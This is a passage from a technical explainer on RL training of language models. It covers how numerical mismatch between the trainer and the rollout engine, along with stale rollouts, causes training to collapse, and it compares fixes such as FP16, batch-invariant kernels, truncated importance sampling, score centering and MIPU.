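$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)$$

where $q$ is the engine's distribution, $R$ is the reward or advantage, and $s$ is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the token. The covariance is the useful part, because it depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. Marek and Ryabinin call the other part drift. It is zero when the programs agree, since the average of $s$ is then zero. In the example, the covariance is zero and the drift is 0.01, measured on the log-odds of A.

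GRPO reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because its advantages average zero over the rollouts for a prompt but not at each point within a rollout. Halfway through a sound solution, the expected advantage is positive, so drift pulls the trainer's probabilities toward the engine's. After a mistake, it is negative, so drift pushes them away.

Marek and Ryabinin tested the effect of a constant bias by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model, on the Countdown number puzzle with a fixed random offset added to the weights of the engine's copy. The offset never grew, but runs still collapsed, and sooner with larger offsets. With one common correction in place, training was stable at the smallest offset, collapsed at about step 180 at the middle one, and collapsed at about step 40 at the largest. So a run can learn normally for a long time and then fail even though the source of the mismatch has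 not changed.

Li and colleagues trained the same model on Countdown with an FP8 engine. After 40 steps without a correction, it solved 26.4% of test problems, compared with 46.5% when the engine ran in BF16. Subtracting the drift from each update brought the FP8 result back to 46.5%, even though the two programs' log-probabilities for long rollouts still differed by about 8.9, a probability ratio of more than 7,000. So a very large ratio for a whole rollout need not harm training once the average bias is gone.

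### Removing the mismatch and nothing else

In an ordinary run, mismatch, gradients and entropy often rise at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one causes the collapse. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by building VeXact, a rollout engine whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the trainer's model code, and both programs run the same batch-invariant kernels. The researchers then ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used rollout engine.

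The first experiments used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO. It makes one update per batch, so stale rollouts could not explain the results, and it doesn't clip, so clipping could not hide the effect of the mismatch. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and it was trained on mathematics problems with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The dense Qwen3-1.7B was also trained with GRPO, with four updates from each batch.

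| Run | Result with vLLM | Result with VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| 30B, REINFORCE, training reward | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Reached 0.753 |
| 30B, REINFORCE, score on held-out competition problems | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | Reached 0.534 |
| 1.7B, GRPO with recomputation, training reward | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 | Stayed near 0.93 |
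| 1.7B, GRPO with bypass, training reward | Fell to about 0.4 | Stayed near 0.93 |

Recomputation and bypass are two ways of calculating the importance ratio. With VeXact they give the same result, so one GRPO run serves as the comparison for both.

The best evidence that the mismatch itself can make a run collapse comes from Zhong and colleagues' experiments with VeXact. Their 1.7B GRPO runs with VeXact were stable with all three seeds they tried. Three stable runs are weak evidence on their own, but VeXact was also more stable on a second set of problems and with a small Llama model.

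However, the experiments cover only mathematics, the GRPO runs used only dense models of one to two billion parameters, and the 30B comparison rests on one run with each engine. A 30B run can also remain stable despite a considerable mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of the same model with an FP8 engine and no correction, and it was stable for 800 steps, but it collapsed within 200 steps when they also cut the engine's stored results for earlier tokens to 4 bits. Their training recipe was different, so the size of the mismatch alone doesn't determine when a run will fail.

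### Recomputation and bypass

When the two programs disagree, there are two candidates for the old probability in the importance ratio. In recomputation, the trainer scores the rollout again with the old weights and uses its own result. In bypass, it uses the probability that the engine recorded while sampling. The two ratios are

$$\rho_t^{\text{recomp}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \rho_t^{\text{bypass}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \rho_t^{\text{recomp}}\, e^{\delta_t}$$

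where $\pi_\theta$ is the trainer's probability under the current weights.

Recomputation leaves the mismatch out of the ratio, so before the first update on a batch, the ratio is exactly 1 for every token, however much the programs disagree. If the engine sampled a token with a probability of 0.4 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the token still receives full weight, although the correct ratio would be 0.025. Zhong and colleagues compared each token's contribution to the loss under the two ratios. They found that recomputation skewed the contributions differently depending on the sign of the advantage, and more strongly for tokens from below-average rollouts. This skew doesn't average out over many tokens, so it can accumulate from update to update.

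Bypass divides by the right probability, but the mismatch can push the ratio outside the clip range before training has changed anything, as *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If $\delta_t$ is 0.3, the ratio starts at 1.35, already above the usual limit of 1.2, so a token from a good rollout contributes no gradient.

The other problem is that the optimizer improves the trainer's version of the policy, but the engine's version writes the next rollouts and usually serves the finished model. Liang and colleagues split the change in the engine's expected reward over one update into three parts:

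$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = \big[J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)\big] + \big[J(\pi_k) - J(\mu_k)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi_k$ is the policy as the trainer computes it after $k$ updates, and $\mu_k$ is the same policy as the engine computes it. Only the middle part measures the trainer's progress. If the trainer's version improves by 1 point but its lead over the engine's version grows from 1 point to 3, the engine's version, which generates the rollouts, gets 1 point worse.

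Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in the first 10 training steps of Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. After each update, they rescored the earlier rollouts to see whether tokens with a positive advantage had become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction, compared with none with VeXact. The zero is surprising because an update that moves one token's probability in the right direction can easily move another's in the wrong direction, even without a mismatch. The comparison supports their explanation of why bypass fails, but they describe the test only briefly, and 17.3% may not be typical of other runs.

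### Why average KL can miss the failure

Many trainers log an average KL estimate to see how far each update moves the policy. In the recomputation run, two common KL estimates stayed nearly flat and close to those of the healthy VeXact run, even as reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps.

Under recomputation, both probabilities in the estimate come from the trainer, so the estimate measures how far the trainer has moved since the rollouts but not how far it is from the engine. Averaging also hides rare tokens. In one of the two estimates, the mean of $-\log \rho_t$, positive and negative values from different tokens can even cancel. Under bypass, where the ratio includes the engine's probability, both estimates rose noticeably.

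But including the engine's probability doesn't always help. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on rollouts from an engine that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, using a correction that centers and clips the updates. In two of three runs, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model and the answers shrank to about 26 tokens. On text that the old engine had written, KL stayed within the range of healthy runs, because the policy had changed mainly on text that the old engine rarely produced. In the trained model's own answers, about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapse.

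### Whether the mismatch is fixed or grows during training

The explanation so far starts from a numerical error that training compounds. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that optimization makes the mismatch itself grow. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. Validation accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch began to rise sharply. The gradient had also been growing, although it should shrink as a model fits its training data, and they took this as a sign of increasing noise. When they cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed low. They hypothesize that noisy updates move the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

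The learning-rate result fits both views. *Beyond Precision* gives an inequality in which the expected progress from an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the penalty for noise is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Reducing the rate tenfold therefore cuts progress by a factor of 10 and the penalty by a factor of 100. But smaller updates would also slow the build-up of a constant bias, so we can't tell from this result whether the mismatch was growing on its own.

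The rise in the measured mismatch is stronger evidence for growth, but it has other possible causes. Zhang and colleagues' measure adds up the gaps over a whole rollout before averaging across rollouts, so longer answers raise it even if the gap per token stays the same. Average answer length in their run jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They also prove an upper limit on the gradient error that is proportional to the square of the length, so such a jump raises the limit 9- to 16-fold. Length doesn't explain the timing, though, since the jump came at around step 110, long before the collapse. The formula of Yu and colleagues implies that a less certain model would also show larger gaps, without any increase in the underlying numerical error.

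The FP16 experiment is harder to reconcile with a fixed bias. FP16 is a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits of precision than BF16, so its rounding errors are about one-eighth as large. If a fixed bias were the only cause, the FP16 run should have lasted noticeably longer, but it collapsed in much the same way as the BF16 run.

Li and colleagues measured the numerical part of the gap separately. They had the trainer score each rollout under the engine's weights as well as its own current weights, and split the total gap into two parts:

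$$\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{train}}}_{\text{policy lag}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{train}} - \log \pi_{\text{rollout}}}_{\text{numerical gap, } \delta_t}$$

With an FP8 engine, the numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training. With an engine that kept its old weights, the lag grew about a hundredfold. The total gap can therefore grow while the numerical error stays the same. But lag can't explain the growth in *Beyond Precision*, where each batch received only one update, so there should have been almost none. Li and colleagues' runs also lasted only 40 steps, too short to show whether the numerical gap grows as a run approaches collapse.

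In the VeXact experiments, removing the mismatch kept the runs stable without a lower learning rate, which suggests that the mismatch is not only a symptom. The mismatch may still grow during training, because optimization may amplify an existing numerical gap, and removing the gap would leave nothing to amplify. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the mismatch as a numerical error that training can amplify if the algorithm doesn't control it. This account fits most of the evidence, but how much the numerical gap grows remains uncertain. A direct test would pass one fixed set of rollouts through both programs at every checkpoint up to the collapse. Because the text would stay the same, longer answers could not cause any increase in the gap, and comparing $\varepsilon_t$ as well as $\delta_t$ would show how much of the increase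 came from the model becoming less certain.

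## Removing or correcting the disagreement

The VeXact experiments suggest that a run can stay stable if the trainer and the rollout engine agree exactly, but exact agreement slows generation. Teams can instead shrink the mismatch with a more precise number format, correct for it in each update, or accept some of it in exchange for faster rollouts.

### Identical kernels

A GPU kernel normally chooses how to split a sum based on the batch size, because the best split for a large batch leaves processors idle on a small one. Batch-invariant kernels don't adjust the split this way, so the order of additions stays fixed. Both programs must use such kernels for every operation that involves a long sum if their results are to agree exactly. Zhong and colleagues built VeXact from existing batch-invariant kernels and added versions for normalization, batched matrix multiplication and mixture-of-experts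 layers. In attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones, they turned off the usual splitting of a long text among several processors.

This approach reduces speed and requires a lot of engineering work. Zhong and colleagues recovered some speed with standard serving techniques, but they do not report how much slower VeXact is than vLLM. Marek and Ryabinin consider complete agreement too demanding to be practical.

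DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has worked to make batch-invariant kernels faster. The technical report on *DeepSeek V4* describes such kernels, which make results identical bit for bit across training and inference. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a commentary on the system, explains that attention uses one kernel for the rounds of work that keep every processor busy and another for the remainder. DeepSeek's compiler also turns off arithmetic shortcuts by default, so that compiled code adds numbers in the same order as handwritten code. Zhong and colleagues take DeepSeek's kernels as evidence that batch invariance can be fast enough for large-scale RL.

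Identical kernels do not help if the engine runs at lower precision than the trainer or holds older weights. In an asynchronous system, different parts of a single rollout can come from different versions of the model. The order of additions can also change if the engine and trainer split the model across different numbers of GPUs, and preventing this requires another kind of kernel.

### FP16 in place of BF16

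In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the rounding errors by using FP16 instead of BF16, without changing the kernels. FP16 is eight times more precise because it has 10 mantissa bits to BF16's 7, but its range is smaller because it has 5 exponent bits to BF16's 8. The largest number FP16 can represent is about 65,500, compared with about $10^{38}$ for BF16.

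FP16 also cannot represent very small numbers, so tiny gradients can round to zero. Loss scaling prevents this. The trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before it computes the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor before it updates the weights. It raises the factor while nothing overflows and lowers it as soon as something does. Training frameworks have loss scaling built in, so switching to FP16 takes a few lines of configuration, and it does not slow the run down. Qi and colleagues expect that values could still overflow in very large models.

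The switch from BF16 to FP16 was tested on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts, chosen so that a sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy in training. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, and then collapsed. With FP16 in both the trainer and the inference engine, accuracy reached 99%, and the differences between RL algorithms almost disappeared. The mismatch between trainer and engine over whole rollouts was about 24 times smaller than in BF16. Keeping the trainer in BF16 and running the engine in FP32 also prevented collapse, but made generation almost three times slower.

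FP16 also helped with other models. A BF16 run with a LoRA adapter collapsed after about 600 steps, and a BF16 run of a 3B Llama-based model became unstable after about 150. The FP16 versions of both runs stayed stable. FP16 also gave better training rewards on a dense 14B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model.

Later results are mixed. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dirhoussi and colleagues that also found FP16 helpful, but the FP16 run of Qwen3-4B-Base in *Beyond Precision* collapsed much like the BF16 run. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the studies used different models and prompts, and Qi and colleagues' main test left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the model. FP16 is easy enough to try early, but a team can't count on it to prevent collapse.

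### FP32 in the output layer

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Khatri and colleagues report that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, found the mismatch was especially large in this layer and used FP32 for it in both programs. This takes far fewer computing resources than running the whole engine in FP32.

Computing the output layer in FP32 raised the fitted ceiling of Khatri and colleagues' baseline from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing this change from their final recipe, on the same dense 8B model, hardly affected the result. The final recipe also limits the importance ratio differently from the baseline, which may already have prevented most of the damage. The gain of 0.09 therefore applies to a recipe with little other protection. Qi and colleagues also point to earlier runs that collapsed despite an FP32 output layer, which is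 unsurprising because rounding errors arise in every layer and the fix removes only those from the last one.

### Reweighting tokens and rejecting rollouts

A correction changes the update without changing the trainer or the engine. It uses the ratio $w_t = e^{\delta_t}$, the trainer's probability for a token divided by the engine's probability for that token under the same weights.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, proposed truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's term in the objective by $w_t$ but caps the weight at a threshold $\tau_{\text{tok}}$, often 2:

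$$J_{\text{TIS}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min(w_t, \tau_{\text{tok}})\; J_t(\rho_t^{\text{recomp}})$$

Here $J_t$ is the clipped GRPO term and $T$ is the number of tokens in the rollout. The token from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.4 in the engine and 0.01 in the trainer, now gets its correct weight of 0.025. If the probabilities are swapped, $w_t$ is 40, and the cap reduces it to 2 so that one rare token can't dominate the gradient.

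Sequence rejection drops the whole rollout if its mismatch is too large:

$$J_{\text{RS}} = \mathbf{1}\big[S(w_1,\dots,w_T) \le \tau_{\text{seq}}\big] \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t(\rho_t^{\text{bypass}})$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In one version that Zhong and colleagues tested, the score $S$ is the sum over tokens of $w_t - 1 - \log w_t$, which is zero when the programs agree on a token and positive when they don't. They give the threshold as 0.001, but the sum would be about 0.4 for an 8,000-token rollout whose gaps have a standard deviation of 0.01, so almost every long rollout would fail. They probably averaged the score over tokens, in which case a threshold of 0.001 allows typical gaps of about 4.5%.

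Training frameworks also offer combinations of the two ideas. Swift's *training inference mismatch* page lists four, since the weight can apply to a token or a whole rollout, and a weight above the threshold can be capped or masked (set to zero).

#### Bias and variance

Correcting whole rollouts is exact in principle, as Li and Liu (2025) show. If $f(y)$ is the reward for rollout $y$ times the gradient of its log-probability, weighting it by the ratio for the whole rollout gives

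$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{rollout}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y)}\,f(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{train}}(y)\,f(y)$$

The engine's probabilities cancel, so the average update is the same as if the trainer had generated the rollouts itself. But the ratio for a long rollout can vary enormously. Li and Liu give an upper bound on the variance that grows as $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far token ratios stray from 1. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by about 3%, $\chi^2$ is about 0.001, and over 8,000 tokens the expression comes to about 3,000.

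Token-level weights vary much less but leave a bias, which Li and Liu show can grow with $T^2$. Each weight corrects for the choice of the current token but not for the earlier text, which the engine also generated. The proof in *Beyond Precision* shows that the difference between the two programs' distributions over earlier text can grow in proportion to position, so its sum over $T$ positions can grow with $T^2$.

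Li and Liu consider the token-level bias tolerable when the policies differ only because of updates that clipping keeps small, but not when the mismatch is large and has several sources. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* favors the token-level view. Its author at first found the sequence-level view more convincing, and attributes much of the confusion to mixing up the formulation that treats a whole answer as a single action with the one that treats each token as an action.

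#### What the corrections achieve

Experiments don't settle whether correcting at the level of tokens or whole rollouts is better. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 tests, token-level truncation raised GRPO's peak to 82% and 88% in the two frameworks, but both runs still collapsed. Masking whole rollouts kept training stable, but learning was slow and stopped at 95%, and the AIME'24 score was 34%, compared with 39% for FP16. In *Beyond Precision*, however, token-level truncation was the only correction that prevented collapse. Most of the others delayed it, and the eventual failure was more complete than without a correction.

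Zhong and colleagues could judge corrections more directly by comparing them with their VeXact run, which had no mismatch. On Qwen3-1.7B, rejection worked better with a score based on $w_t$ than with one based on the importance ratio, which also grows as the policy learns. Truncation and rejection together followed the VeXact run most closely. This result covers one small model on mathematics, with thresholds taken from earlier work, so other models may need different thresholds. Rejection also discards rollouts that might have been useful.

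It also matters how a correction combines with clipping. Liang and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen3-4B with an FP8 engine:

- Clipping the full ratio of the trainer's current probability to the engine's blocked too many tokens, and the score never rose for long.
- Clipping only the change since the rollout and multiplying by an uncapped $w_t$ let the model learn, but the gradient had large spikes.
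- Capping $w_t$ at 2 gave the best balance of learning and stability.

The main drawback of correction is that the trainer has to score every rollout with the old weights. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this extra forward pass makes up about 25% of the trainer's computation, though runs that already use recomputation do this pass anyway. Corrections also don't close the gap between the version of the policy that the trainer improves and the one users get.

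### Lowering the learning rate on a warning sign

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues kept the mismatch low by training at a tenth of the usual learning rate, but that slows the early part of a run, when training is still healthy. They chose the surge in average answer length as the signal to start lowering the rate. This surge came at about step 110 for Qwen3-4B-Base and about step 90 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

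Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The interval is about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurred. For the 4B model, the interval was 204 steps, so the rate fell from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at step 204 and reached its minimum at step 816.

| Model | Interval in steps | Interval divided by surge step | Result |
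|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| 4B | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better |
| 4B | 250 | 2.3 | Collapsed later |
| 8B | 100 | 1.1 | Slightly below the best |
| 8B | 160 | 1.8 | Best |
| 8B | 204 | 2.3 | AIME'24 accuracy declined |

The pattern is consistent, but the factor of 1.8 comes from these six runs of two closely related models. Starting too late did more harm than starting early. The schedule needs no extra compute and can be combined with other fixes. It stabilized the FP16 run and a run with token-level masking, both of which had collapsed without it, and it improved validation accuracy when added to truncation.

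The method did not prevent instability with FP8 rollouts. Liang and colleagues used intervals of 249 steps for a 1.7B model and 234 for a 4B model. Average scores were more than a point higher than with plain GRPO, but both runs deteriorated when training continued. The method also depends on a surge in answer length, and a run can become unstable without one.

### Subtracting the drift

Marek and Ryabinin's score centering removes the drift directly. From the gradient for the sampled token, it subtracts the average gradient over all possible tokens $v$, weighted by the engine's probabilities $q_v$:

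$$\tilde{s}_{y_t} = s_{y_t} - \sum_v q_v\, s_v$$

In the earlier example, the engine samples token A with probability 0.51 and token B with probability 0.49. The gradient on the log-odds of A is +0.50 when A is sampled and −0.50 when B is sampled, so the drift is 0.01. Subtracting this drift from both gradients gives +0.49 and −0.51, and their average is $0.51 \times 0.49 - 0.49 \times 0.51 = 0$. When both tokens get the same reward, the model no longer changes on average.

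Uncapped importance weights would also cancel the drift, but they can become very large for rare tokens, and capping them brings back some of the drift. Score centering avoids this problem because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on which token the engine sampled.

The method needs the engine's probabilities for every possible token, and storing them all would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and use the trainer's rescaled probabilities for the rest. This worked as well as storing everything, and run times were within 1% of those of the other methods. They measured this with their own engine, not vLLM.

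With a mild mismatch, score centering did about as well as truncation, and it did better only when the mismatch was severe. A 30B mixture-of-experts model was trained with an engine whose attention cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, used only 4 bits. With an FP8 engine and a 4-bit floating-point cache, score centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncation 51%. With an 8-bit integer engine and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, truncation 12%, and every other method less than 5%. Score centering had four or five seeds in these two settings and truncation three or four, but most of the other methods had only one.

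Rollouts in the 30B experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin use the exaggerated mismatch as a stand-in for longer runs with a milder one, but whether it is a good stand-in is untested. Score centering also doesn't correct everything, because it still uses the engine's distribution to estimate which tokens earn rewards. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the engine's weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncation or masking.

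### Undoing updates that do not carry over to the engine

Even a corrected update can improve the trainer's version of the policy more than the engine's. Liang and colleagues therefore test each update before keeping it. Their method, Monotonic Inference Policy Update (MIPU), has four steps:

1. The trainer computes an update with truncated importance sampling and sends the new weights to the engine.
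2. The engine generates several answers to each prompt in a validation batch.
3. The trainer scores these answers and calculates $\hat{T} = -\,\mathrm{mean}(r_i \hat{A}_i)$, where $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ and $r_i$ is the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, averaged over its tokens on a log scale.
4. If $\hat{T}$ is below $-c$, where $c$ is a small tolerance, both programs return to the previous weights.

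Suppose a good answer has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.01, and a bad answer has an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.99. The trainer gives the good answer a higher probability than the engine does, and the bad answer a lower one, so $\hat{T}$ is −0.01. With a tolerance of 0.001, the method undoes the update. The test doesn't compare the new policy with the old one, so it can't guarantee that every accepted update is an improvement, despite the method's name.

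With FP8 rollouts, MIPU averaged 66.7% on five mathematics benchmarks for a 4B model, compared with 64.4% for plain GRPO and 65.7% for learning-rate decay. For a 1.7B model, MIPU averaged 54.0%, GRPO 50.9% and learning-rate decay 52.2%. Differences of one or two points could come from the choice of seed. The stronger result is that MIPU stayed stable to the end of training at both sizes, while the GRPO, masking and learning-rate runs all deteriorated.

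The test does more than reduce the number of updates. A run that used the test without truncation rejected 53.5% of updates and its score stayed stable, while a control run that rejected 67.0% at random still collapsed. But the test can't turn poor updates into good ones, and without truncation the average score was only 62.8%. A tolerance that is too strict also stops learning. In one run, the test rejected nearly every update after about step 280. The method also requires an extra batch of rollouts and a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state at every step, which would add considerable overhead for a large model.

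### Accepting a mismatch for faster rollouts

Generating rollouts can take most of a training step, and *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a synchronous system in which it takes about 80%. In the paper's tests at NVIDIA, running the engine in FP8 made generation 10% to 20% faster for a dense 8B model and 30% to 50% faster for a 30B mixture-of-experts model. Storing the attention cache in FP8 as well raised the gain for the 8B model to 44%, because the engine had room to work on more rollouts at once. If generation takes 80% of a step, making it 44% faster shortens the whole step by about 24%.

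The trainer can stay in BF16, but the system must convert the new weights to FP8 after every update. Qiu and colleagues left the output layer at higher precision because errors there directly affect the token probabilities. On the 8B model, FP8 rollouts with truncation at 2 gave about the same accuracy as BF16 rollouts, but accuracy was noticeably lower without truncation.

Truncation did not keep training stable in a longer test on the 30B model. With a BF16 trainer and an FP8 engine, the mismatch grew, then spiked around step 700, and accuracy dropped sharply. When the trainer also ran in FP8, the mismatch was smaller and accuracy stayed close to that of a BF16 run. Training was no faster, so the benefit came from the closer match between trainer and engine.

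FP8 training has its own risk because the more precise of the format's two variants has a narrow range. When Qiu and colleagues used that variant for gradients too, the run collapsed after about 500 steps as more and more gradients went out of range. Using the wider-range variant for gradients avoided the collapse.

Unlike the run that failed at step 700, Marek and Ryabinin's 30B run stayed stable for 800 steps with an FP8 engine and no correction. Rollout length may explain the difference, since Marek and Ryabinin limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens, while Qiu and colleagues allowed about 20,000. A short test with short answers can therefore make FP8 rollouts look safer than they are.

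### Comparing the options

Qi and colleagues found that corrections added almost nothing once both programs ran in FP16. A team whose model's values fit within FP16's range can therefore start with FP16 and add a correction if the mismatch still grows.

| Option | Cost | Evidence | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in both programs | Slower generation and much engineering | Stable where vLLM runs collapsed, at 1.7B and 30B | Finding the cause of a collapse, or a team that can write its own kernels |
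| FP16 in both programs | A few lines of configuration and loss scaling | Stable in many settings, but one 4B run still collapsed | Early choice when the model fits the range |
| FP32 output layer | Extra work in one layer | Large gain in a baseline, little in a full recipe | Cheap addition to a recipe with few other protections |
| Truncated importance sampling | One extra forward pass | Helps in most tests, but some runs still collapsed | Default for BF16 or FP8 rollouts |
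| Truncation with sequence rejection | The same, plus discarded rollouts | Closest to the exact run at 1.7B | Long answers, where mismatch builds up |
| Learning-rate decay after a length surge | Slower learning late in the run | Stable at 4B and 8B, but not with FP8 rollouts | Runs with a clear surge in answer length |
| Score centering | Under 1% more time, plus stored probabilities | Best under severe mismatch, with short answers | Heavily quantized engines |
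| Testing and undoing updates (MIPU) | Extra rollouts and a saved copy at every step | Only stable method in one FP8 comparison, at 1.7B and 4B | Small models with a large mismatch |
| FP8 rollouts | A larger mismatch, so a correction is needed | 10% to 50% faster generation, but one 30B run crashed | Runs in which generation takes most of the time |

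## Limiting how far each update moves the model

Even if the trainer and the rollout engine agreed exactly, the trainer would often learn from stale rollouts, which an earlier version of the policy generated. Staleness pushes the importance ratio away from 1, just as a mismatch between the trainer and the engine does, but it results from choices teams make for speed. Teams can limit staleness by restricting how far the policy moves before fresh rollouts arrive.

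### Why rollouts go stale

Generating a batch takes at least as long as generating its longest answer, and extra hardware doesn't shorten that time. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to use the extra hardware, which is to sample a very large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model once on each. In the paper's largest setting, 8,192 rollouts were split into eight mini-batches of 1,024. The first update used rollouts from the current policy, but by the eighth, the policy had already been updated seven times since the rollouts were generated.

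Asynchronous systems add staleness because sampling continues while the trainer works. Khatri and colleagues compared two arrangements. In PPO-off-policy, the engine generates a large batch and the trainer makes $k$ updates from it. In PipelineRL, the engine receives new weights after every update and uses them immediately, even for half-written answers. The trainer waits if it gets $k$ updates ahead of the engine.

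With $k = 8$, the two arrangements reached similar ceilings, but PipelineRL did so with less compute. Khatri and colleagues attribute this to less idle time and to rollouts that stay closer to the current policy. They chose 8 as the best limit for PipelineRL in their set-up, although they report in the appendix that 4 worked equally well.

### Why the policies have to stay close

A verifiable reward scores a whole rollout, so the exact objective weights each reward by the probability ratio for the whole rollout:

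$$J_{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,R(x, y)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that sampled the rollout, as the engine computes it. GRPO and its relatives use a separate ratio for each token instead. Zheng and colleagues justify this by writing each token's ratio as $1 + u_t$. The ratio for the whole rollout is the product of the token ratios, and if every $u_t$ is small,

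$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 + u_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

The approximation drops all products of two or more $u_t$. What remains is a sum over tokens, so the exact objective has nearly the same gradient as a token-level one:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{seq}} \approx \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

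If every ratio in a 1,000-token rollout is 1.0001, the product of the ratios is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If every ratio is 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. At 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. The error is usually much smaller in practice because real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. Still, the longer the answer, the less each token's ratio can differ from 1 before the approximation becomes inaccurate.

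These ratios include both the numerical mismatch and the change in the policy since the rollout. The approximation holds only when both are small, although the argument doesn't include a threshold for either.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using 4,096 mathematics problems, an FP8 engine and answers of up to 32,768 tokens. With one update per batch, there was almost no staleness, and the most stable method was a simple policy gradient with a correction for mismatch. Without the correction, the run collapsed quickly. Dividing each rollout's loss by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. This fits the argument, because the division changes the gradient.

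With two or four updates per batch, runs without clipping collapsed early. Stability also required fixing which sub-networks processed each token, a technique specific to mixture-of-experts models. The stable runs reached about the same peak scores as training on fresh rollouts. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for fresh rollouts on Qwen2.5-7B. The model trained on stale rollouts scored lower on test problems, and its answers stopped getting longer.

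### Four ways to handle the ratio

PPO's clip stops a token's gradient once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that the advantage favors. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps this rule but sets the two bounds separately:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

The usual values are 0.2 for $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and 0.28 for $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. The upper bound matters most for unlikely tokens. With a bound of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving gradient once it reaches 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the bound lets rare tokens gain a little more probability in each round, which helps keep the model's answers varied. DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens sampled for a prompt, so a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short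 answer.

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) clips whole rollouts. It replaces the token ratios with a single length-normalized ratio, which Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, write as

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log \rho_{i,t}\right)$$

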